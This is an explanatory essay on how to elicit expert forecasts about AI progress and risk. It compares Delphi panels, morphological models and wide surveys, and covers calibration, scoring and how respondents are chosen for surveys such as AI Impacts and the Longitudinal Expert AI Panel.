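# Eliciting forecasts in contested fields where experts are few: panels, morphological models and wide surveys

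## What expert elicitation is, and what makes a field hard to elicit

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for getting judgements, usually probabilities or ranges, from people with relevant knowledge. Public bodies and companies use it when they must make a decision before conclusive evidence exists. Roger Cooke, who developed one of the field's main methods, describes an example in the magazine Resources. For a study of food-borne disease that the World Health Organization completed in 2016, 74 experts estimated the rates at which pathogens reach people through food in each region. The development of artificial intelligence raises the same problem on a larger scale. Laws, safety rules and investments depend on when machines might match human workers and what would follow, and no dataset contains the answers.

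Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University, who has run many elicitations on climate and energy, warns against treating expert elicitation as a cheap alternative to research. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, he explains that it is useful when a decision must be made before the research could be finished. An elicited probability is one person's degree of belief, given all the evidence that person has. The probabilities of all the possible outcomes must still add up to one, as the laws of probability require, but two competent people can give different numbers without either having made a mistake.

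### What an elicitation yields

The simplest output of an elicitation is a probability. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause a catastrophe by late 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. On average, the specialists put the chance that AI systems acquiring dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by then at 21.5 percent, assuming that governments and companies carry on as they do now.

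When asked about a quantity or a date, respondents usually give a range with percentiles. Someone who names 2031, 2045 and 2100 as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for an event thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it happens before 2031, an even chance before 2045, and a 5 percent chance after 2100. The years from 2031 to 2100 are that person's 90 percent band, and 2045 is the median.

Ratings of plausibility or severity, such as from 1 to 5, are less precise. They are quick to give, which helps when there are dozens of items to judge, but they may not show what each person meant by a 4. Words such as "likely" are even less precise. Members of the Executive Committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board once put numbers on the uncertainty terms proposed for the agency's cancer guidelines. Morgan reports that the lowest probability they would call "likely"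 differed between members by four orders of magnitude.

An elicitation can also produce a set of internally consistent scenarios, with or without saying how likely each one is. For someone deciding what to prepare for, these may be more useful than a date. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend using forecasts about AI in roughly this way, to structure scenarios rather than to supply a single year. Their review comes from the American research organisation RAND; language models drafted most of its text and the researchers checked it.

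### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of a hundred events to which a well-calibrated person gives a 70 percent probability, about seventy occur. Likewise, about nine in ten true values should fall inside a person's 90 percent ranges. Because one event cannot show whether "70 percent" was a good answer, analysts check calibration with a set of seed questions, whose answers they know or will soon know. Cooke gives the example of an expert whose 90 percent ranges contain only 2 of 10 true values. If the ranges were well calibrated and the questions independent, a result that poor would occur less than once in two million tries. Milder errors of this kind are common, and Morgan cites 21 studies, with over 10,000 questions in total, as clear evidence that people tend to make their ranges too narrow.

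For events that either happen or do not, the usual measure is the Brier score. Take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, square the result, and average over all the questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst, and anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50 percent every time. Suppose three people forecast the same ten events, and eight of the events happen.

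| Forecaster | Answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80 percent for all ten | 0.16 |
| Bert | 95 percent for all ten | 0.18 |
| Clara | 90 percent for the eight that happened, 10 percent for the two that did not | 0.01 |

Bert's overconfidence worsens his score. Anna is perfectly calibrated, but she has no idea which two events will fail. Clara is less well calibrated, since everything she put at 90 percent came true, but her score is sixteen times better than Anna's because she could tell the events apart. The Brier score therefore mixes calibration with informativeness. Cooke objects to this and scores his experts on the two separately, measuring informativeness by how narrow their ranges are.

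All such scoring needs known outcomes, and the largest questions about AI do not have them yet. Saeri and colleagues therefore describe their percentages as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

### From Delphi to surveys of AI researchers

The formal technique goes back to RAND, where a group of logicians and mathematicians ran experiments in the early 1950s on how well groups of experts predict, according to Dayé (2018), in *How to train your oracle*. The Delphi method grew out of that work. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, described its aim as obtaining the most reliable consensus of opinion in a group of experts. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, described the procedure. People answer a questionnaire anonymously, the organisers return a statistical summary, the group answers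 again, and the final result is also a statistic. In most of the RAND experiments the answers drew closer together with each round. This agreement did not show that the answers were accurate, and *Delphi Critique*, an early attack on the method, attributed it to group suggestion. It also claimed there was considerable evidence that lay people's and experts' answers were indistinguishable in most cases.

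In nuclear safety and other hazardous industries, major accidents are too rare for past statistics to be a good guide, so risk analysts asked specialists for the missing figures. Structured expert judgement developed in this kind of work. In Cooke's version, the analyst tests every expert on seed questions and gives more weight to those who do well. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe its use during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat, in public health policy and in civil aviation safety. Psychologists, meanwhile, worked on forecasting newsworthy events. In a five-year tournament organised by a US intelligence research agency, Philip Tetlock's team selected the top 2 percent from a pool of more than 3,000 forecasters. These were the first superforecasters, people with a top accuracy record in earlier tournaments and usually no special knowledge of the subject.

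Surveys about AI draw on all of this. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016; reposted online in 2025) surveyed experts about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The research group AI Impacts uses the term more strictly, for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, respondents gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2061 in the first survey, 2059 in the second, 2047 in the third, and 2042 in the fourth, which was run in December 2024 but not published until September 2026. Delphi is also still in use. Saeri and colleagues, for example, ran their study in three anonymous rounds.

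### Scarcity, division and interdisciplinarity

Expert elicitation is harder when few people know the subject (scarcity), when those who know it disagree (division), or when no one knows all of it (interdisciplinarity). People who call a subject like AI too uncertain for experts conflate these difficulties, which can occur separately. For example, a handful of volcanologists may be the only people who understand a particular volcano, yet share one discipline and agree with each other.

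A field can have many researchers but little knowledge that supports prediction. AI Impacts could send its latest invitation to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in one year. Morgan says people can know a great deal about a topic and still have little basis for forecasting it, and he advises more doubt the more an outcome depends on individual and social behaviour instead of on well-tested models. Sarma and colleagues note that nobody has a track record in predicting human-level AI. The computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton said in September 2026 that a 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he also said "nobody knows how to estimate it".

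Almost any group of AI researchers is divided. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction, or a comparable and permanent loss of control over the future, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk between 60 and 80 percent, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak. Some replied that too little is known for any estimate.

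Experts' forecasts also seem to depend on where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers and found those at universities more sceptical of explosive growth in AI than those at the companies building the most advanced systems. Twenty-five interviews are too few to establish the size of that gap, but a gap of this kind makes a forecast depend on who is invited. Better definitions would not remove such differences. Sarma and colleagues trace part of the disagreement over dates to people meaning different things by human-level AI, but find that much remains even among people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data.

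Experts from different disciplines can seem to disagree when they are forecasting different things. In an example from the same review, a computer scientist expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist expects no major effect on jobs before 2045. They may both be right, because one is forecasting what a machine can do and the other how an economy will use it. The AI Impacts survey shows a similar gap within a single profession. The even-chance year for the automation of every occupation was 2098, 56 years after the year for HLMI, although a machine that does every task better and more cheaply would seem to cover every occupation. The researchers who ran the survey say the reason is unclear and that wording may account for part of the gap. Another possibility is that machine-learning researchers are less expert on questions that involve employers and labour markets.

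The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes one response to narrow expertise, a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and strong forecasters. The panel covers several disciplines, but each member still has to answer questions outside his or her own. Olaf Helmer, who co-wrote the 1963 Delphi paper, wanted to go further. In a 1967 passage reprinted in the Institute for the Future's *Our Future History*, he recommended simulated conflicts, in which a player has to consider many aspects of a situation however narrow his specialty.

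### Panels, morphological models and wide surveys

An expert panel is a small, selected group, typically 5 to 30 people, whom an analyst questions under a set protocol. In a Delphi panel, the questioning takes place in anonymous rounds. Cooke puts the usual number of experts in science and engineering at around ten. With so few people, the analyst can brief each one, ask for reasons and set seed questions. Morgan wants the panel to represent every major school of thought, whatever its share of the profession, unlike the sample for an opinion poll. This leaves much to the judgement of whoever draws up the list. The distinction between panels and surveys is also no longer clear. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the 2026 Delphi study had 272 participants from 37 countries and from academia, industry, government and civil society.

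The Swiss astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed general morphological analysis (GMA), in which an analyst splits a problem into dimensions and lists the conditions each could take. For AI, these might be the speed of progress (slow or fast), who holds the technology (one developer, a few, or everyone) and international control (a treaty or none). A configuration is a complete scenario with one condition from each dimension, so this example has 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 configurations. The group then judges whether each pair of conditions is compatible, a step called cross-consistency assessment. If its members decide that a treaty could not keep up with fast progress, the three configurations containing that pair drop out and nine remain. An economist and an engineer can argue over one pair at a time without stating probabilities, but the result shows only which scenarios are possible, not how likely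 each one is.

A wide survey puts the same questions to hundreds or thousands of people, or to anyone qualified who responds. It can show how opinion is distributed across a field, which ten people cannot, but this depends on the sampling frame (the list or rule from which respondents come) and on who responds. AI Impacts draws its list from academic publications, and its authors think this under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who have been publishing less at those venues. Portfolio reports that 2,052 of the 19,874 addresses produced an answer, about 10 percent, and that 1,580 respondents remained after the authors removed people they had invited by mistake. If those who answered think differently from those who did not, the result suffers from non-response bias, which a larger mailing will not remove. The organisers also need a rule of aggregation, such as a median or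 a weighted average, to combine the answers into one.

### The case for a broad net

A single assembled group of researchers normally builds a morphological model. In *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) argued that this approach suits established problems in science or policy, where expertise is relatively abundant. They argued that the organiser should consult a wide range of people when a subject is controversial, little known and interdisciplinary. They therefore filled their own model of AI futures using a survey that reached from company safety teams to online forums.

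They make the argument briefly, to justify their own design, and some of its premises support it better than others. Division and interdisciplinarity are good reasons to want varied respondents, but variety does not require large numbers. A dozen well-chosen people can represent the main camps and disciplines, as Morgan's way of selecting a panel assumes. A survey adds an estimate of how many people belong to each camp, but that estimate is only as good as the sampling frame and the response.

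Scarcity, by contrast, is a reason to survey fewer people. If few people can predict the course of AI, a wider survey adds mostly people who cannot, and they soon outnumber those who can. Their answers do no harm if their errors cancel out, or if the analyst can tell who knows something and weight the answers accordingly. But errors are unlikely to cancel when everyone has read the same papers and watched the same product launches, and weighting requires a way to identify who can predict well before the field's main events have happened.

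## Establishing whether anyone is an expert, and what they can be asked

An organiser has to find out whether anyone can predict the matter at all before looking for the people who predict best. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, puts the question of whether there are any experts ahead of every choice of method. He thinks it reasonable to ask climate scientists for the average global temperature 150 years from now. He doubts that anyone can usefully be asked where the stock market, the price of natural gas or the size of the world economy is heading, however much economists know about them.

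Whether experts can forecast a quantity depends on more than how far ahead they must look. *Uncertainty in long-run forecasts of quantities* (Morgan, 2018) gives the example of specialists in orbital mechanics, who can calculate where the Earth or Venus will be at noon on 1 January 2100 to within a few metres. But according to the Harvard Gazette's *Putting the estimate back in estimates* (2014), Morgan said that nobody "in their right mind" can predict American oil and gas prices ten years ahead, even to within 50 percent. Forecasters repeatedly expected a steep rise in coal prices that never came, and forecasts made between 1960 and 1980 of US energy production in 2000 missed by a wide margin.

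Even within science, the people who know a subject best may not be the best at predicting in it. *Predicting experimental results* compares forecasts of experimental outcomes by academic experts and non-experts. The researchers could identify a group of non-experts who outperformed the academics by looking at signs such as effort, confidence and accuracy on other forecasts.

### Regularities and feedback

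Daniel Kahneman studied how intuitive judgement fails, and Gary Klein studied the skill of firefighters and nurses. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they settled on two conditions for trusting an experienced person's judgement. There must be stable links between signs a person can observe and what happens later, and the person must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise appears only under conditions like these.

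Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could recognise a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, using signs some of which were missing from the medical literature. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because if public information could predict a share's performance, the price would already reflect it. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who had intuitions about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the infection and made his predictions come true.

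A person can be an expert at one task and not at another. Auditors judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud less well, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein think this is normal among professionals. An AI researcher may be very good at guessing whether a change in training will improve a model, because the result arrives within days or weeks, but have no practice at predicting when office work will be automated. The researcher's confidence will not show which of these judgments to trust, since people cannot reliably tell their sound intuitions from their unsound ones.

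Kahneman and Klein wrote about intuition, but a forecast can also come from calculation, and a well-tested model can then substitute for personal experience. Astronomers have had no feedback on predictions for 2100, and climate scientists have had none on predictions for 150 years ahead. Both rely on models that other people have tested many times against other data.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had already looked for the difference in the task instead of the person. Livestock judges, test pilots, astronomers and insurance analysts did well in the evidence he reviewed, while stockbrokers, court judges, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts did poorly. These are the main features that he thought separated their work:

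| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do poorly when |
|---|---|
| what they judge stays the same | what they judge keeps changing |
| they judge things | they judge human behaviour |
| they agree on what they are looking at | they disagree on what they are looking at |
| problems are fairly predictable | problems are less predictable |
| tasks repeat | each task is new |
| they get feedback | they get none |
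| objective analysis is possible | only subjective analysis is possible |
| the problem splits into parts | the problem does not split |

*Superintelligence Reading Group 2* notes that the features of AI prediction fall mostly on the right of the table. An organiser can use the table to identify questions that experts may answer poorly, but not to estimate how wrong their answers will be, because it gives no level of accuracy for any combination of features.

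### Tetlock's political experts

The best-known test of experts on the right-hand side of that table is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock recruited 284 specialists, who together gave more than 80,000 probabilities. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, describes how participants divided ten points among three possible outcomes for each political or economic event. For example, a government might lose ground at the next election, keep its position or strengthen it. Economic growth might fall below 1.75 percent, between 1.75 and 3.25 percent, or above 3.25 percent. The project ran for almost 20 years because Tetlock had to wait for the outcomes.

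The specialists were persistently overconfident, and their long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers, according to Kahneman and Klein's summary. Kahneman and Klein blame the environment and conclude that long-term political forecasting is impossible. They argue that the 20th century would surely have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody could say how.

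That goes further than the results do. If specialists only match newspaper readers, their special knowledge adds little, but both groups might still be predicting something. Tetlock's own later work is evidence against the view that prediction is impossible in general. His team identified the first superforecasters in a forecasting tournament with questions on topics such as conflict in the East China Sea and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), the team's best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50 percent in 86.2 percent of daily forecasts. This is less impressive than it sounds if most of the questions were about whether something unusual would happen soon, because anyone who always answered no would usually be right. The team also did 60 percent better than the simple average of a control group of untrained people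 working alone, which is harder to explain away. Political events seem partly predictable over short periods, which is compatible with the failure to predict them over long ones.

The scores may also understate what specialists know, because a researcher who wants to tell good forecasters from bad ones has reason to leave out questions that every specialist would get right. It is uncertain how far results about elections and growth rates apply to a technology. They probably apply best to the parts of an AI forecast that depend on governments, companies and voters.

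A similar finding about AI forecasts resulted from a spreadsheet error. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace identified the error in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. More recent surveys support their separate observation that the experts contradicted one another.

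### A test for a proposed question

An organiser can put these findings to work by asking four things about any question before sending it to anyone.

1. Could people who disagree now agree, on a stated date, about what had happened?
2. Does the answer depend on something that has behaved regularly so far, or that a well-tested model describes?
3. Have the intended respondents judged similar cases and soon learned the outcome?
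4. Does one discipline cover the question?

A question needs rewriting before it can yield a forecast if people could not later agree on what the outcome was. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, want every question to be verifiable at least in theory. Where there are regularities and respondents have had feedback, the organiser can fairly ask for a probability or a range and use it as a forecast. Where there are regularities but little feedback, the organiser can still ask for a range, but it should be wide and the organiser should add seed questions. Without either, respondents can say which outcomes are possible and what would lead to each, but any percentages they give are a record of opinion. A question that spans several disciplines needs to be divided.

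The form of the answer also depends on the kind of question. For a quantity, Hanea and colleagues recommend asking for percentiles, typically three. For the probability of a one-off event, they would ask for a best estimate with lower and upper bounds, because giving bounds may make people think harder, but they would use only the best estimate. The bounds have no clear meaning for such an event, since there is no series of similar events whose frequency could fall between them.

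Respondents should be able to say that a question is outside their expertise. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, experts complained that the questionnaire let them mark "very low confidence" but not "out of my expertise", a difference they considered very important. Averaging both kinds of answer treats someone who has judged the evidence to be weak the same as someone who lacks the knowledge to judge it.

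### The test on three questions about AI

A first example is the score that the best AI system will reach by the end of next year on a particular benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. Developers publish new scores often, so machine-learning researchers who write down their forecasts get quick feedback. Their discipline covers most of the question, although the score also depends on what companies decide to build and release. Anyone can look up the result if the question specifies the version of the benchmark, who runs it and which tools the system may use, since each of these can change the score. Many survey questions about AI are harder to check. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a report by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on their 2023 survey for AI Impacts, defines a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it within a year if it chose to.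 A forecast of feasibility therefore can't be checked if no laboratory tries the task.

The organiser can fairly ask experts for percentiles of the benchmark score, but should first extrapolate the recent trend. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared human judgement with mechanical rules. The rules were more accurate in 63 studies and the humans in 8, with no difference in the other 65. Rules do well where regularities are weak because they apply those regularities consistently, but they do badly once conditions change. Experts are therefore most useful when they can give a reason to expect a break in the trend.

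The share of work hours assisted by AI in 2030 is a harder case. Today's assistants spread only after ChatGPT launched in late 2022, so hardly anyone has made a four-year forecast of their use and been able to check it. Machine-learning researchers know something about what the tools will be able to do, labour economists about how employers take up new technology, and lawyers about what regulators may forbid. The question can be resolved only if someone measures the hours, so whoever writes it must specify a country, a survey, and whether an hour counts as assisted when a program checks spelling in the background. Respondents can then fairly give a range based on some patterns from earlier technologies, but a single best estimate would suggest more knowledge than anyone has.

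Nobody has had feedback on their forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, and almost every discipline is relevant to the question. The question is also hard to resolve, because under AI Impacts' definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), someone would have to check the machine on every task. The answers also depend heavily on the wording. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half for the probability that it would exist by a given year. The first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Forecasts this sensitive to wording are a weak basis for planning. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, "not AI forecasting", though they think the answers are one useful piece of evidence among others.

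On this test, organisers should ask which routes might lead to human-level AI, what could block them, and what would follow in each case. There is a reasonable argument for asking for probabilities as well, because governments that plan for the technology must act on some view of how soon it may come, and an explicit number is easier to criticise than an unstated assumption. Organisers can publish those numbers as opinion, with the wording of the questions that produced them.

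A narrower definition makes the question more like the benchmark case. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, suggests asking when machines will be able to replace median-skilled workers in 70 percent of occupations, at the cost of a human worker and after 12 months of training. For someone worried about losing control of AI, it proposes asking about a few occupations, such as AI research, computer security and negotiation, with a 90th-percentile worker as the standard. An examiner could test systems against either definition, and respondents would get feedback as systems met the standard in one occupation after another.

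### Dividing a question among disciplines

Splitting a question lets people answer the part on which they have had feedback. Morgan teaches this with the example of a colleague's trip to the airport, which he splits into reaching the car, driving, and getting from the car to the gate. In his climate work, he asked scientists how far temperatures would have risen 200 years after a doubling of carbon dioxide, so they did not have to predict how much fuel people would burn. The question about work hours can be split the same way. Machine-learning researchers can say which office tasks AI will do reliably by 2030, and economists can then say what share of hours would involve AI in each case.

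*Health Opportunity Costs* examines what a health system gives up when it spends money on one treatment instead of another. Researchers first asked clinical experts for their judgements on the main disease areas, then asked policy experts to consider these before giving their own. The policy experts did not need to know the medicine, but any error in the clinical experts' judgements carried over into theirs.

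When a question is divided among experts by field, people may disagree about who should judge each part. Researchers in Belgium who were choosing places to measure residents' exposure to pollution asked five environment and health scientists, seven policy experts and seven social scientists to assess the candidate sites, each judging only matters within their own field. *Opening the research agenda for selection of hot spots for human biomonitoring* reports that natural scientists inside the project then insisted on judging the public-health and research aspects themselves, and got their way after an intense debate.

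The greater problem arises when the parts affect each other. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* lists a standard criticism of the Delphi method, that experts cannot judge future events in relation to other developments. It also gives Cooke's reply that many such failings come from using a method badly. His reply is reasonable when influence runs one way, from medicine to health policy or from carbon dioxide to temperature, because the organiser can then put the questions in that order. With AI, the influence is circular. Better systems bring in revenue, which pays for better systems, and an accident can lead to laws that slow both research and use.

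Suppose engineers give a 50 percent chance that AI will be able to do most office work by some date, and economists give a 50 percent chance that employers will be ready to hand it over by then. If neither affects the other, the chance of both is the product, 25 percent. If employers become ready exactly when the systems are capable, it is 50 percent. If capable systems alarm governments into forbidding their use, it could be close to zero. The two groups' separate answers are consistent with all three results. The organiser could find the chance of both by asking the economists to assume that the systems are capable, provided they can picture that world well enough to judge it. If they cannot, the answers support only a range from 0 to 50 percent, and the organiser may do better to drop the number and describe the different ways in which the two could combine.

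## Choosing the respondents

After dividing a question among disciplines, an organiser has to decide who counts as an expert in each one. There is no formal qualification for predicting AI, so organisers rely on evidence they can look up or ask about, such as where a person has published. Seven criteria are common, and many studies combine several of them.

| Criterion | Whom it admits | Whom it misses | How to check it |
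|---|---|---|---|
| Publication venue | Recent authors at chosen conferences or journals, including students and minor co-authors | Company staff who do not publish, and other disciplines | Look up the paper and the person's part in it |
| Citations | Senior researchers with long careers | Younger researchers and most engineers | Citation databases, after removing namesakes |
| Employer | People who know unpublished work | University and independent researchers | Staff pages, credits on technical reports, a question about the current job |
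| Peer nomination | People known in the field but absent from public lists | Anyone outside the nominators' circle | Require nominees to meet a separate criterion |
| Self-rated expertise | Anyone confident of knowing the subject | Modest specialists | Seed questions |
| Forecasting record | People with tested accuracy | Specialists who have never entered a tournament | Scores, and the subjects of the questions behind them |
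| Open call | Anyone interested enough to answer | People who do not see the call or do not care | Ask about background and compare with a known population |

Most earlier surveys of AI experts recruited authors from leading AI conferences, as Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues point out in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). This makes it easy to recruit thousands of people. But economists and security specialists rarely publish at those conferences, so organisers end up asking machine-learning researchers about economics and security too.

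Choosing respondents by citation count favours older researchers. When Müller and Bostrom listed the 100 most cited authors in AI, they first had to remove those who had died, and the rest were older than the average academic. Murphy and colleagues countered this on their own panel by picking highly cited computer scientists from separate age groups. Citation counts are also a poor way to find people who work in industry. The same team had counts for 95 percent of the computer scientists on the panel but only 59 percent of the people from industry.

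Selecting by employer reaches company staff directly, but they may have a financial interest in the answer and are hard to recruit. Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 18 percent of the people Murphy and colleagues first tried to reach and 8 percent of those who responded. Nominations added 172 invitees. Each had to qualify under one of the panel's other categories or have more than 1,000 citations, with a threshold of 300 for doctoral students and other junior researchers. Only seven of the nominees who enrolled failed this test, so it had little effect on which nominees took part.

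People's ratings of their own expertise are easy to collect but unreliable. Lee, Steyvers and colleagues (2012) asked people to put items in order, such as American holidays through the calendar year, and used a statistical model to estimate each person's knowledge from the rankings alone. The model's estimates matched people's accuracy better than their self-ratings did, whether they gave those ratings before or after the task. Such models depend on knowledgeable people giving similar answers, so they may work less well for forecasts about AI, where people can also agree because they share a mistake.

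Of the criteria in the table, only a forecasting record measures accuracy directly, but most superforecasters earned theirs on geopolitical questions. An open call admits respondents without assessing them first. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or human-level AI) on the public forecasting website Metaculus seem to come from people who are unusually interested in AI.

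### Whether status predicts accuracy

Publications, citations and nominations all measure standing in a field. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether people with high standing give more accurate answers. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 people from fields such as medicine, epidemiology and ecology, ranging from near-novices to people with decades of experience. After introducing themselves, participants privately rated, from 0 to 10, how well they and everyone else would do on test questions. Each group answered five to ten factual questions from its own field, discussed the answers, and answered again.

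People's ratings of their own expertise correlated strongly (0.85) with their peers' ratings of them. The agreement was strong even in groups of near-strangers who had heard only a one-minute introduction. Peers also gave higher ratings to people with more years of experience.

These ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. Across the six groups, the correlation between rating and accuracy ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 before discussion and from −0.12 to 0.47 after it, where a positive value means that higher-rated people were more accurate. None of the correlations was statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues conclude that only testing can identify the accurate people. Status may still help a little, because higher-rated people did somewhat better after discussion in four of the six groups, and a moderate correlation can easily be non-significant in groups this small. But an organiser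 who picked the best-regarded person would often have done worse than one who averaged the whole group's answers after discussion.

The workshop organisers chose participants for their relevant training, so the results do not show that people without it would be suitable respondents. The questions also had known answers, and status could matter more or less in forecasting than it did there. Only one of the 124 people who came to the workshops withheld answers, which may reassure organisers who worry that eminent people will refuse to sit a test.

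### Who answered the early surveys

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked each of four groups when there would be an even chance of HLMI, and how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of that.

| Group | Answers | Even chance of HLMI | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60 percent |
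| Participants in conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90 percent |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55 percent |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50 percent |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75 percent |

The AGI participants supplied 42 percent of the answers. Their median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) matched the overall median, while every other group's was eight to ten years later. The midpoint of the four group medians is 2049. The AGI participants also gave the highest probability of an "extremely bad" outcome for humanity, 24 percent, compared with 8 percent among the most cited authors.

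The AGI group was so large partly because its members knew who was asking. Müller and Bostrom had helped to run the AGI conferences, and Müller had organised the philosophy conference. Sceptics were harder to recruit. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had spoken at the philosophy conference, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether the majority who did not respond thought differently.

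Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that only 29 of the 170 answers to Müller and Bostrom's survey came from leading AI researchers, and that people who work on AGI might be predisposed to expect it soon. He used the same definition of HLMI to survey 200 authors from two AI conferences, 101 robotics specialists and 548 readers of an online article about a program that had beaten top poker players. The median year for an even chance of HLMI was 2061 among the AI authors, 2065 among the robotics specialists and 2039 among the readers. The gap was wider for a 90 percent chance, which the readers put at 2060 and the AI authors at 2109. Müller and Bostrom's pooled median for an even chance, 2040, was within a year of the readers' and two decades earlier than the AI authors'.

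Walsh's survey of readers is weak evidence about the public, although he concluded that the public might need to lower its expectations of AI. The readers had chosen to read an article about an AI victory and then take a survey linked at the end, and 85 percent of them had a degree.

Neither survey separates a person's job from their research community. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) does, using responses from 164 people who attended AI conferences in 2018. Of these, 119 attended two general conferences in Stockholm, and 45 attended a conference in Prague on human-level AI, which included the annual AGI meeting. Respondents predicted when AI would be able to do 50, 90 or 99 percent of the tasks that people are paid to do. The paper estimates the effect of which conference they attended, holding occupation, region and gender constant.

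Students, academics, engineers and executives gave similar dates. But for a single system that could do 99 percent of tasks, people at the Prague conference gave dates slightly less than half as many years away, assuming the analysis used natural logarithms. Their ranges were also narrower. Conference, occupation, region and gender together explained no more than about 16 percent of the variation in dates for any scenario. An organiser can therefore shift the median a long way by choosing a different conference, although knowing which conference someone attended does little to predict their answer.

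### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started its standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025 and questions its members about once a month. Murphy and colleagues began with the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult, drawn from four fields. They found computer scientists through citations and top-rated conference papers, and economists through publications on AI, an existing panel of economic experts and conference attendance. They found industry staff through credits on advanced models and employment at well-funded AI companies. For policy, they approached research staff at leading institutions. They also invited people from *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI.

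The first lists contained 1,773 names. Because too few people joined, the team expanded them to 4,013, of whom 280 completed at least one survey. With nominees and others, the panel reached 339 experts:

| Field, by current job | Experts | Examples of who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 76 | 41 are professors |
| AI industry | 76 | 20 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
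| Economics | 68 | 54 are professors |
| AI policy | 119 | Staff of Brookings, RAND and similar organisations |

Sixty of the 67 superforecasters invited also take part, along with about 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the public group had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies, so they are probably more attentive than the average citizen.

Twenty-eight percent of the expert respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, compared with 14 percent of the people on the first lists. This difference could affect answers to questions about AI. Murphy and colleagues counted anyone working on AI safety or catastrophic risk as having such ties. When they gave these respondents less weight to restore the original proportion, the overall results barely changed. However, weighting corrects only for traits the organisers recorded, and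 people of the same age, with the same job and affiliations, may still differ in how much they expect from AI.

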